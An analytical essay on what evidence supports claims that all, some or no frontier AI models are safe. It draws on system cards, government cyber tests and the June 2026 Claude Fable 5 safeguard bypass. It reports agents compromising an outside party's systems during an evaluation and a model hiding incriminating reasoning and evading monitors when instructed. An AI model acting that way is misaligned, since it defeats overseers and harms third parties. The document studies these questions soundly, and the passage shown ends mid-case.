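# Evidence for claims that all, some or no frontier AI models are safe

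## Frontier models, safety claims and the three sources of evidence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. When a company releases one, the company, government testers and journalists all make claims about whether it is safe, and customers and regulators act on those claims. The claims are hard to compare because the people making them often mean different things by "safe" and examine the model under different conditions.

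Two statements about GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, seem to conflict. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models did this without human help and that the institute's staff had not planted a route into the network.

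The two statements are compatible. AISI ran its test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards working, as they are for the public. AISI therefore measured what the models can do without the safeguards, while OpenAI judged whether the safeguards are good enough. In the document containing that judgement, OpenAI also conceded the models' ability by placing Astra in its highest category of cyber capability. The AISI result does not help OpenAI's case either, since a test with the safeguards off can neither confirm nor refute a claim about them. The summary of Constantin's (2026) article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentions that the safeguards were off in all 12 runs, but anyone who sees only the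 headline will miss this.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes descriptive statements, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as a judgment that the model is safe enough or its risks are adequately mitigated. It reserves the term "frontier AI safety claim" for the normative kind. The two statements also differ in this way, since AISI's count of successful runs is descriptive and OpenAI's sentence is a safety claim. A safety claim needs, besides test results, a premise about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can supply.

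### Which models are at the frontier

Whether a model is "among the most capable" depends on how it ranks against others, and lawmakers have generally wanted a criterion that is easier to check. The European Union and California both chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

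The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs to this class, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also place a model in the class regardless of its compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one, so a claim about "all frontier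 models" would cover it only if "frontier" were defined by the European threshold. If the developer then used another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would exceed both thresholds.

Compute is a practical criterion because a developer knows it roughly in advance. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. But compute measures the resources used to train a model and is only an indirect measure of its abilities. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and an older model stays above a fixed threshold long after better ones have overtaken it. Both laws therefore provide for updates. The Commission must amend the European thresholds when necessary to reflect the state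 of the art, and the Californian department must recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept either compute threshold but also include any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons, however small the model. This brings in small models that the compute thresholds would miss, but the resulting category no longer tracks the frontier in the ordinary sense.

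Under any definition, the set of frontier models keeps changing. The European Commission notes that the models in its class may change over time. OpenAI alone published four sets of safety documents in under eleven weeks in 2026: *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers a model named GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. Not every model in them is a candidate for most capable in the world, but a researcher who finished a survey of "all frontier models" at the end of October would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra. The 7 October document covers updates to two existing models that kept their names, so an undated result for "GPT-6 Sol" may describe a model that customers can no longer use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, are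 the other two developers whose models come up most often in safety claims, and they also replace their models frequently.

### What "safe" can refer to

In one sense of the word, a model is safe if it lacks dangerous capabilities, so that it could not do much damage even with every restraint removed. To decide when an ability has become dangerous, developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance at which they promise stronger protections. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

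OpenAI assessed Astra partly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers score in the same way for every model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers to these public tasks in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded from the combined results that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Crossing a threshold determines which protections the developer must provide, but does not by itself show whether the public release is dangerous.

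Two models from the same release can fall on different sides of a capability threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to advance AI research), while GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

Second, "safe" can refer to a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help to someone who asks for it. OpenAI uses several in layers. It trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and looks afterwards for accounts that show signs of abuse. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a "universal" jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Testers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker, either by hand or with another AI model that generates attempts.

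Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents the number as a result of its work on the model's trained refusals, so it probably does not reflect what the classifiers that back up those refusals would catch. The risk that remains at 8.5% also depends on how often an attacker can try again before somebody closes the account. The result supports the claim that Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, but calling it resistant without a comparison would need more evidence.

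The third sense of "safe" concerns whether a model causes harm that nobody asked for. Companies increasingly run models as agents, giving them a task and a set of tools and letting them work through many steps on their own. A safe agent stays within its permissions, respects restrictions and reports honestly on its work. Developers usually discuss this under the heading of alignment. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents working through a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside party. OpenAI afterwards took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added "honeypots", which are tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the honeypots in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These tests, too, ran without the production safeguards, which was appropriate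 because the aim was to see how the model behaves when nothing blocks it.

A model can behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) as the best-aligned model it had released, but also as likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk; *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces the passage. In a separate risk report, Anthropic explains that the model is more capable than earlier ones, works with more autonomy and is better at getting around restrictions. If misbehaviour becomes rarer but each instance can do more damage, the total risk may still rise.

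A single model can therefore improve in one sense and get worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the three separately for GPT-6 Astra. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model has more dangerous cyber capabilities, resists jailbreaks better and keeps more reliably to its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. "Safer than its predecessor" is therefore a fair summary of only some of these findings. The gains also do not always carry over to the next release. In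 material reviewed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that it had to adjust the refusals of the GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks slipped.

Some definitions of "safe" are broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, covers misuse and unintended behaviour, but also information security (the theft of a model or of users' data) and social effects such as addiction to AI. A model might pass every test of hacking ability and agent conduct and still be a poor companion for a distressed teenager.

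### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the findings above come from the developers, who test a model before anyone else can and publish the results at release in a document called a system card. The one for GPT-6 Astra has chapters on refusals, jailbreaks, health questions, false statements, alignment, monitorability and dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and lets them do so in a system card. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property, so a company can comply with this part of the law without discussing many lesser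 harms.

Developers who report on their own models also have a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues call reliance on these reports "grading their own homework" and want outside experts to check them. Several bodies already do part of this work, including AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long and difficult a task a model can complete without help. Apollo Research specialises in deception and hidden aims, and FAR.AI, another nonprofit, red-teams models' safeguards and keeps a leaderboard. Commercial firms also take part. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", although the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened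 targets.

An independent evaluation is a test or review by a body other than the developer, but the developer may still influence it. AISI could test the Astra models without their cyber safeguards only because it had a version that the public cannot use. The outside alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra by AISI and Apollo Research appear as sections of OpenAI's own system card, so readers have to check whose finding each sentence reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, and a company that grants deeper access can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's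 independence.

The remaining source is what happens once a model is in use. These events have an advantage over tests because the users, targets and consequences are real. However, somebody has to notice and report them, and reports seldom include the number of uses in which nothing went wrong, which makes it difficult to calculate an incident rate. This source also overlaps somewhat with testing. The Hugging Face incident was a real intrusion into someone else's systems, but it took place during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

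Official reporting will fill only some of the gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, but readers may well be unable to tell which model was involved in an incident.

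Public incident monitors are easier to consult, but their entries need to be read before they are counted. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that collects news reports and sorts them into incidents and hazards. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) has a summary, labelled by the site as AI-generated, that describes the model's launch, the concerns surrounding it and some earlier attacks involving other OpenAI tools. Anyone tallying entries by model name would therefore have counted Astra's release against it.

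## Stating a claim in full: which models, which uses, how often

The sentence "frontier models are safe" doesn't specify which models or which uses the speaker means, and readers are more likely to notice the first omission than the second. The same model may translate contracts without trouble, but give a novice dangerous help with malware and delete files without permission when it works as an agent. Anyone who calls this model safe without qualification is making a claim about all of these uses, perhaps unintentionally.

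Older branches of engineering assess safety for a specified use. Engineers assess a self-driving car, for example, for an "operational design domain", which covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast this with work on frontier models, which usually looks beyond any one application, for example at whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the assumption that safety is a property of models. In their view, trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model itself, and sometimes in the surrounding system or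 the setting where people use it. The reply is about where developers should put safeguards, so a reader can accept it and still hold that a claim of safety must specify a use.

Here, a use (including deliberate misuse) consists of a request or task, the person who submits it, and the tools and safeguards in place.

### Four claims and what would settle them

Logicians call words such as "all" and "some" quantifiers. A claim about safe models has one quantifier over models and another, implicit in the word "safe", over uses. Let S(m, u) mean "model m is safe in use u". The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

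| Claim | In full | In symbols | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are safe | Every model is safe in every use | ∀m ∀u S(m, u) | Every model proves safe in every use | One failure by one model |
| Some are safe | At least one model is safe in every use | ∃m ∀u S(m, u) | One model proves safe in every use | At least one failure by every model |
| Some are unsafe | At least one model is unsafe in at least one use | ∃m ∃u ¬S(m, u) | One failure by one model | Every model proves safe in every use |
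| None is safe | Every model is unsafe in at least one use | ∀m ∃u ¬S(m, u) | At least one failure by every model | One model proves safe in every use |

Two claims are contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) traces to Aristotle. "All are safe" and "some are unsafe" are contradictories, as are "some are safe" and "none is safe". But "all are safe" and "none is safe" are only contraries, meaning they cannot both be true but can both be false. A critic who finds one dangerous model refutes "all are safe" but does not show that none is safe. "Some are safe" and "some are unsafe" can both be true.

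Some of these relations hold only if the set contains at least one model. In modern logic, "every S is P" is true when there are no S, so "all frontier models certified under this scheme are safe" would be true even if the scheme had not certified any models.

A small invented example shows how much evidence each claim needs. Suppose there are only three models and four uses:

| | Coding | Medical questions | Customer service | Translation |
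|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Model B | Safe | Fails | Safe | Safe |
| Model C | Safe | Safe | Safe | Not yet tested |

Model A's failure at coding proves "some are unsafe" and refutes "all are safe". No later result can change that, although people may still dispute whether the event was a failure. The other two claims, "some are safe" and "none is safe", depend on how Model C handles translation. If C is safe there, "some are safe" is true, and proving it took four results for one model. If C fails, "none is safe" is true even though nine of the twelve combinations of model and use turned out well, so the claim does not mean that every model is dangerous in everything it does.

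Real models have far more than four uses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), there are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Nobody can test enough inputs to fill in a whole row of the table, so observation alone can't prove "some are safe". That claim requires only one safe model, but it covers every use of that model, so proving it takes an argument that extends to uses nobody has tried. A single harmless answer shows only that one model was safe in one use, ∃m ∃u S(m, u), which almost nobody would deny. One well-documented failure is enough to prove "some are unsafe".

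Evaluators have argued about how much this asymmetry matters. In the discussion of *We need a science of evals*, an essay from Apollo Research, one commenter contrasts "there does not exist a setup X where model M does Y" with "here is a setup X where model M did Y". The commenter thinks the second kind of statement is much easier to establish and would be enough for many policy decisions, since one alarming demonstration can prompt a government to act. The respondent agrees that demonstrations are useful but predicts that people will treat a lack of findings as evidence of safety anyway, especially when a release depends on it. That seems right, so even evaluators who set out only to look for failures have to say what their clean results cover. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same distinction for capabilities,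 where tests can establish a lower bound but not an upper one.

### One attack for each model, or one attack for all

When a claim contains two quantifiers, their order matters. Let W(a, m) mean "attack a works on model m". "For every model there is an attack that works" is ∀m ∃a W(a, m), which allows a different attack for each model. "One attack works on every model" is ∃a ∀m W(a, m), which requires the same attack to work on all of them. The second claim implies the first, but the reverse does not follow, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother.

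Similarly, in the three-model example, if Model C turned out to fail at translation, every model would fail at something, but there would be no single task at which all three failed. The phrase "an attack works on every model" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that one attack works on all the models or that each model is vulnerable to some attack.

Whether each model has its own weakness or one attack works on all of them affects what people should do. If each has its own weakness, an attacker who has broken one model must start again on the next, and a company can escape a known attack by switching suppliers. If one attack works on all of them, switching does not help, and publishing that attack exposes every customer at once. The two claims also need different evidence. Five testers who break five models in five ways have shown that each model can be broken. To show that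 one attack works on all five, someone must run the same attack on each. The term "universal jailbreak" is confusing here because it refers to a jailbreak that works across requests, which may work on only one model.

"Every model has an attack that works" is what the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, calls an "all-and-some" statement. He discusses the example "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Each substance that dissolves is an instance of this statement, but a substance that has not dissolved does not refute it, because someone may find a solvent later. Similarly, a red team that breaks a model has found an instance of the claim about attacks, but a team that gives up after a month has not refuted it. Testers can prove the claim for a fixed list of models by breaking every one, but if it also covers future models, they can neither prove nor refute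 it.

Watkins's solution is to limit the search. He regards "a cure exists" as irrefutable, but "a cure exists which is discoverable after, say, three years' hard research" as testable. A similar claim about attacks might be that a team of two experts will break any model on a given list within 40 hours, using only the public product. A team that fails within those limits has refuted the claim.

*Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) showed that Watkins had overstated his case. Economists assume that for every consumer there is a mathematical function representing their preferences. This is an all-and-some statement without limits, yet observation can refute it, because a consumer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot have such a function. But Mongin's counterexamples all concern abstract objects such as functions. An attack is an input that somebody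 can type, so Watkins's point still applies to claims about attacks.

### Three readings of "safe"

So far, "safe in a use" has meant that the model never fails in that use. People often mean something weaker, such as that the model fails less often than a stated rate or is no more dangerous than what already exists.

People who agree on how often a model fails can still disagree about whether it is safe, because they may apply different standards. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 3 in every 10,000 harmful requests. It is unsafe if "safe" means that it never fails, or that it fails no more often than the previous model, whose rate was 2 in 10,000. It is safe if the standard is its developer's limit of 10 in 10,000, or the rate of a competitor's model that fails on 20 in 10,000.

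A participant in the discussion of *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes strict guarantees from probabilistic forecasts. A strict guarantee would be close to a mathematical proof that a model will not behave in a certain way, even when people find better techniques for eliciting the behaviour. A probabilistic forecast gives a range for what the model can do, and developers agree in advance that the 95% upper bound must stay below a threshold. Current testing is unlikely to provide strict guarantees for a general-purpose model, so most defensible safety claims will be about rates or ranges.

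Aircraft engineers also work with rates. In the discussion of *We need a science of evals*, the reply gives the example of a claim that, within a certain temperature range, a wing's material will break on average once in ten million flight miles. The commenter argues that such claims are easier to make for aircraft, because a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and speed describe most of the conditions a plane will meet. Language models operate in conditions that vary in many more ways, so the natural response is to make claims about narrower uses.

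A claim about a failure rate also needs to specify the unit, such as failures per request, and the mix of uses. Even one failure per million requests would mean about 100 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million requests daily. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. If 1% of requests concern biology and the model fails on all of them but on no others, its overall failure rate is 1%.

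If "safe" means safe compared with something else, the claim needs to name what the model is being compared with. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) studies how AI companies turn test results into public statements. One of its cases is the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI compared the model's text with articles written by people, and its voice with human speakers. It rated the voice low-risk and reported that the text "marginally" crossed into medium risk. The overall label, "Medium", omits both the comparison with people and the difference between text and voice.

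Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a large increase in risk over many releases. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth release after the starting point could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Stating the absolute level of risk alongside the comparison guards against this. Anthropic's policy, as Samadi describes it, requires the company's risk reports to cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

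### "Refuses 94%" and "safe enough to release"

Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, among other examples, the claim that a model refuses 94% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. Taken alone, this claim is descriptive, unlike the normative claim that a model is "safe enough to release". Someone with the same prompts, model version and scoring rules could check the 94% figure.

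The same figure can be descriptive or normative, depending on how a paper uses it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose classing a claim as normative if a paper uses it in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue that a model should be released, that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. A refusal rate would be descriptive in a table of results but part of a safety claim in a conclusion recommending release. They apply this rule loosely in their own tables, where they class a HarmBench pass rate as normative without mentioning how an author uses it.

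Getting from a measured refusal rate to a claim of safety requires a premise about acceptable risk, such as "a model that refuses at least 90% of these prompts is safe enough to release". Writers often leave this premise out, which makes it hard for readers to ask why 90% should be enough. One possible objection is that users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94^10) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests will fail every time and others will succeed quickly, but the calculation shows why a refusal rate cannot justify a release without some assumption about how hard attackers will try.

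### "Most", "two of five" and "frontier models deceive"

Many claims about AI models, such as "most frontier models are safe", use neither "all" nor "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) explains that logicians can rewrite "every planet is round" as "everything is round, if it is a planet". Claims with "most" can't be rewritten this way, because "most things are safe, if they are frontier models" would be true just because most things are not frontier models. "Most" makes sense only as a share of a particular set, so the writer has to name the set. The writer should also say what is being counted. If three of five models are safe but the other two have 90% of the users, most of the models are safe but most people are using an unsafe one.

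"Two of the five models failed" avoids this problem if the writer names the five. The claim is exact, and a reader can check it model by model, but it gives no information about a sixth. When the numbers are small, "two of five" is nearly always better than "some". In logic, "some" means "at least one", which is compatible with all five failing, but many readers will take it to mean "some but not all".

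Claims with no quantifier are the hardest to interpret. "Frontier models deceive" is what linguists call a generic, a generalisation that does not specify how many members of a group have the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "ticks carry Lyme disease", which people accept although only about 1% of ticks do. Yet people reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. No fixed percentage can explain both judgements, so a generic cannot be a loose way of saying "all", "most" or "some".

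The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie suggests that people accept generics about dangerous properties, even when few members of a kind have the property, because it helps to know which kinds of thing to avoid. Experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman support this. When only a small minority of an unfamiliar kind of animal had a property, people were more willing to accept the generic if the property was dangerous. Other theories tie the meaning of generics to what is normal for a kind, which fits "tigers are striped" better than "ticks carry Lyme disease". The linguist Ariel Cohen reads some generics as comparisons. On that reading, "frontier models deceive" could be true if frontier models were more likely to deceive than other models, even if most of them never did.

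The claim "frontier models deceive" is vague about which models deceive and how often. It is a generic, a generalization that tolerates exceptions, so one honest frontier model would disprove "all frontier models deceive" but not "frontier models deceive". The verb doesn't specify a frequency either. "Mary smokes after work" does not mean that she does so every day, and "this model deceives" could mean that it deceives in one conversation in ten or one in a million.

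Leslie also suggests that exceptions matter more when they have a striking property of their own. People may reject "books are paperbacks" because the other books are hardbacks, whereas a tick without Lyme disease merely lacks a property. If she is right, people could accept "frontier models deceive" and reject "frontier models are honest" given the same data, even if nine models in ten were honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this idea needs more testing. If correct, the idea would explain why people keep arguing over the bare sentences after they agree on the data. Bare sentences can also mislead, because readers often assume a much higher frequency than the writer had evidence for.

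### Filling in "frontier models are safe"

The remedy is to replace the sentence with one that has all its parts. The models and numbers here are invented:

| Part | What the original leaves open | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Which models, as of what date? | Models A, B and C, in the versions on sale on 1 November 2026 |
| Configuration | With or without safeguards? | The public products with all safeguards on |
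| Uses | Doing what? | Answering a fixed set of requests for malicious software, in a chat window without other tools |
| Attacker | Who is trying, and how hard? | People without security training, using published jailbreaks and up to ten tries per request |
| Failure | What counts as unsafe? | Code that runs and does the damage the person asked for |
| Rate | How often? | On fewer than 1 in 100 requests |
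| Period | When? | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Confidence | How sure are the testers? | 95%, for each model separately |

A claim stated in full might read: "From 1 to 30 November 2026, we tested models A, B and C in the versions on sale on 1 November, with all public safeguards on. People without security training used published jailbreaks and had up to ten tries per request. Each model produced working malicious code for fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests in our test set, with 95% confidence for each model."

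This claim is much longer than "frontier models are safe" and covers much less, but a reader can tell what would refute it. Good evidence that Model B complied with 5% of these requests in November would refute it. A break-in by professional hackers would not, nor would a failure of a version released on 15 November. Because the attacker has ten tries at each request, the rate counts requests on which any try succeeded, so it will be higher than the rate per try. The words "for each model" matter because three separate 95% statements, if their errors are independent, will all be correct only about 86% of the time.

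Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to provide an inventory of their claims, with a "scope statement" that covers several of these parts. It gives the system's version and configuration, the test environment, the components in place (such as scoring and monitoring) and the remaining uncertainty. In their invented example, a model stays at or below a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on 2,400 prompts. The scope statement specifies a particular version with relaxed refusals and disabled safeguards, running offline and without agent tools. It also states that nobody has estimated how often the AI judges score an answer wrongly. This is much more detail than most public claims give, but the example still doesn't specify an attacker or a period. Another of their sample claims gives an exact interval but describes the result backwards.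 It says that training "reduces" the refusal rate, although the rate rises from 71% to 94%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 19.4 to 26.7 percentage points.

The completed sentence about models A, B and C is still purely descriptive, so a school and a security company could both accept it but disagree about whether a rate below 1 in 100 is safe enough.

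## What a single failure refutes

The philosopher of science Karl Popper based *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* on the asymmetry between proving a universal claim and refuting one. Universal statements, he wrote, "are never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". If a claim implies that an event cannot happen, and the event happens, the claim is false, no matter how typical the event was or how many other cases went well.

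Popper knew that a defender can always reject a refutation without breaking a rule of logic, by adding an assumption, changing a definition or refusing to believe the observation. He argued that a scientific attitude rules these moves out, but in practice it is hard to tell an evasion from a fair objection. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one genuine counter-instance refutes a universal statement, but a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because bias or faulty measurement can produce an apparent conflict. Popper compared deciding whether a counter-instance is genuine to a jury's verdict, which follows an agreed procedure and which a later court can overturn. He also wanted people to set "criteria of refutation" before they look at the evidence. Claims about AI models often lack such criteria, which led to much of the argument over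 Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### "Never" and "rarely"

Suppose a developer makes four claims about a model: that it never helps with a cyberattack, that testers found no case of it doing so before release, that it helps on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, and that it helps less often than its predecessor. A month later a user shows that the model helped with an attack. The first claim is false. The second is still true, since it describes what testers found before release. The other two may be true or false, and how much one failure should lower confidence in them depends on how many requests people had tried.

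A single failure can refute the claim that a model never fails without refuting the claim that it rarely fails. Critics tend to write as if the failure had refuted both. Developers tend to make the opposite mistake and write as if it had refuted neither, even when their advertising said "safe" without qualification and many customers will have understood that to mean the model never fails. It helps to test the failure against the exact claim the developer published.

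### Checking a reported failure

Most defences against a reported failure are that it concerned another version, was outside the claim's scope, did no harm, or can't be repeated. Any of these can be a good objection. They are easiest to judge in a fixed order, because there is little point in arguing about harm before establishing which model produced the output.

1. Did it happen as described? A transcript, a log or a second party who has examined the evidence is worth more than an account from someone who heard about it.
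2. Which model was it, in which version, and with which safeguards switched on?
3. Does the claim cover this use, including the person making the request, the tools available and the date?
4. Does the outcome count as a failure under the claim's own definition? If the claim was that the model gives no information of a certain kind, it is no defence that the information was harmless. If the claim was that the model gives attackers nothing new, harmlessness is a complete defence, provided that someone has made the comparison.
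5. Can someone else repeat it? Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input may fail once and then work. A good record of one failure is enough to refute "never", even if it does not recur. A claim that attackers can bring about the failure at will needs repetition.
6. How often does the claim allow failures?

An objection is fair if it relies on words that were in the claim when the failure occurred. If the developer adds the words afterwards, it has made a new claim. A narrower claim is often better, but the old claim remains refuted and the new one needs its own evidence. A company that called its chatbot "safe" and now calls it "safe for adults without technical training" has to show that it tested the chatbot with such adults.

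### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use".

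Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon got past the cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other companies' models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

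The first three checks present little difficulty. Both sides agree that the bypass worked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company's first account, its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, mentions only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

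Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports an official's remark that another company had jailbroken Mythos, but Anthropic referred to Fable 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5, so there would have been little to bypass in that model. The official probably meant that the researchers had used Fable to reach Mythos's abilities. They used the released product with its safeguards on, which "general use" clearly covers.

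The dispute was about the fourth check, whether the outcome counted as a failure.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also explained that its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. By this account, the researchers had reached the margin but not the dangerous behaviour beyond it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In a letter summarised in Bracy's *The global implications of the White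 House's export controls on Anthropic*, nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, saying that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

Officials described a far more serious failure. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That contradicts Anthropic's account. The article gives no test result to support the officials' claim, though the government may have had one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked who had done the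 analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

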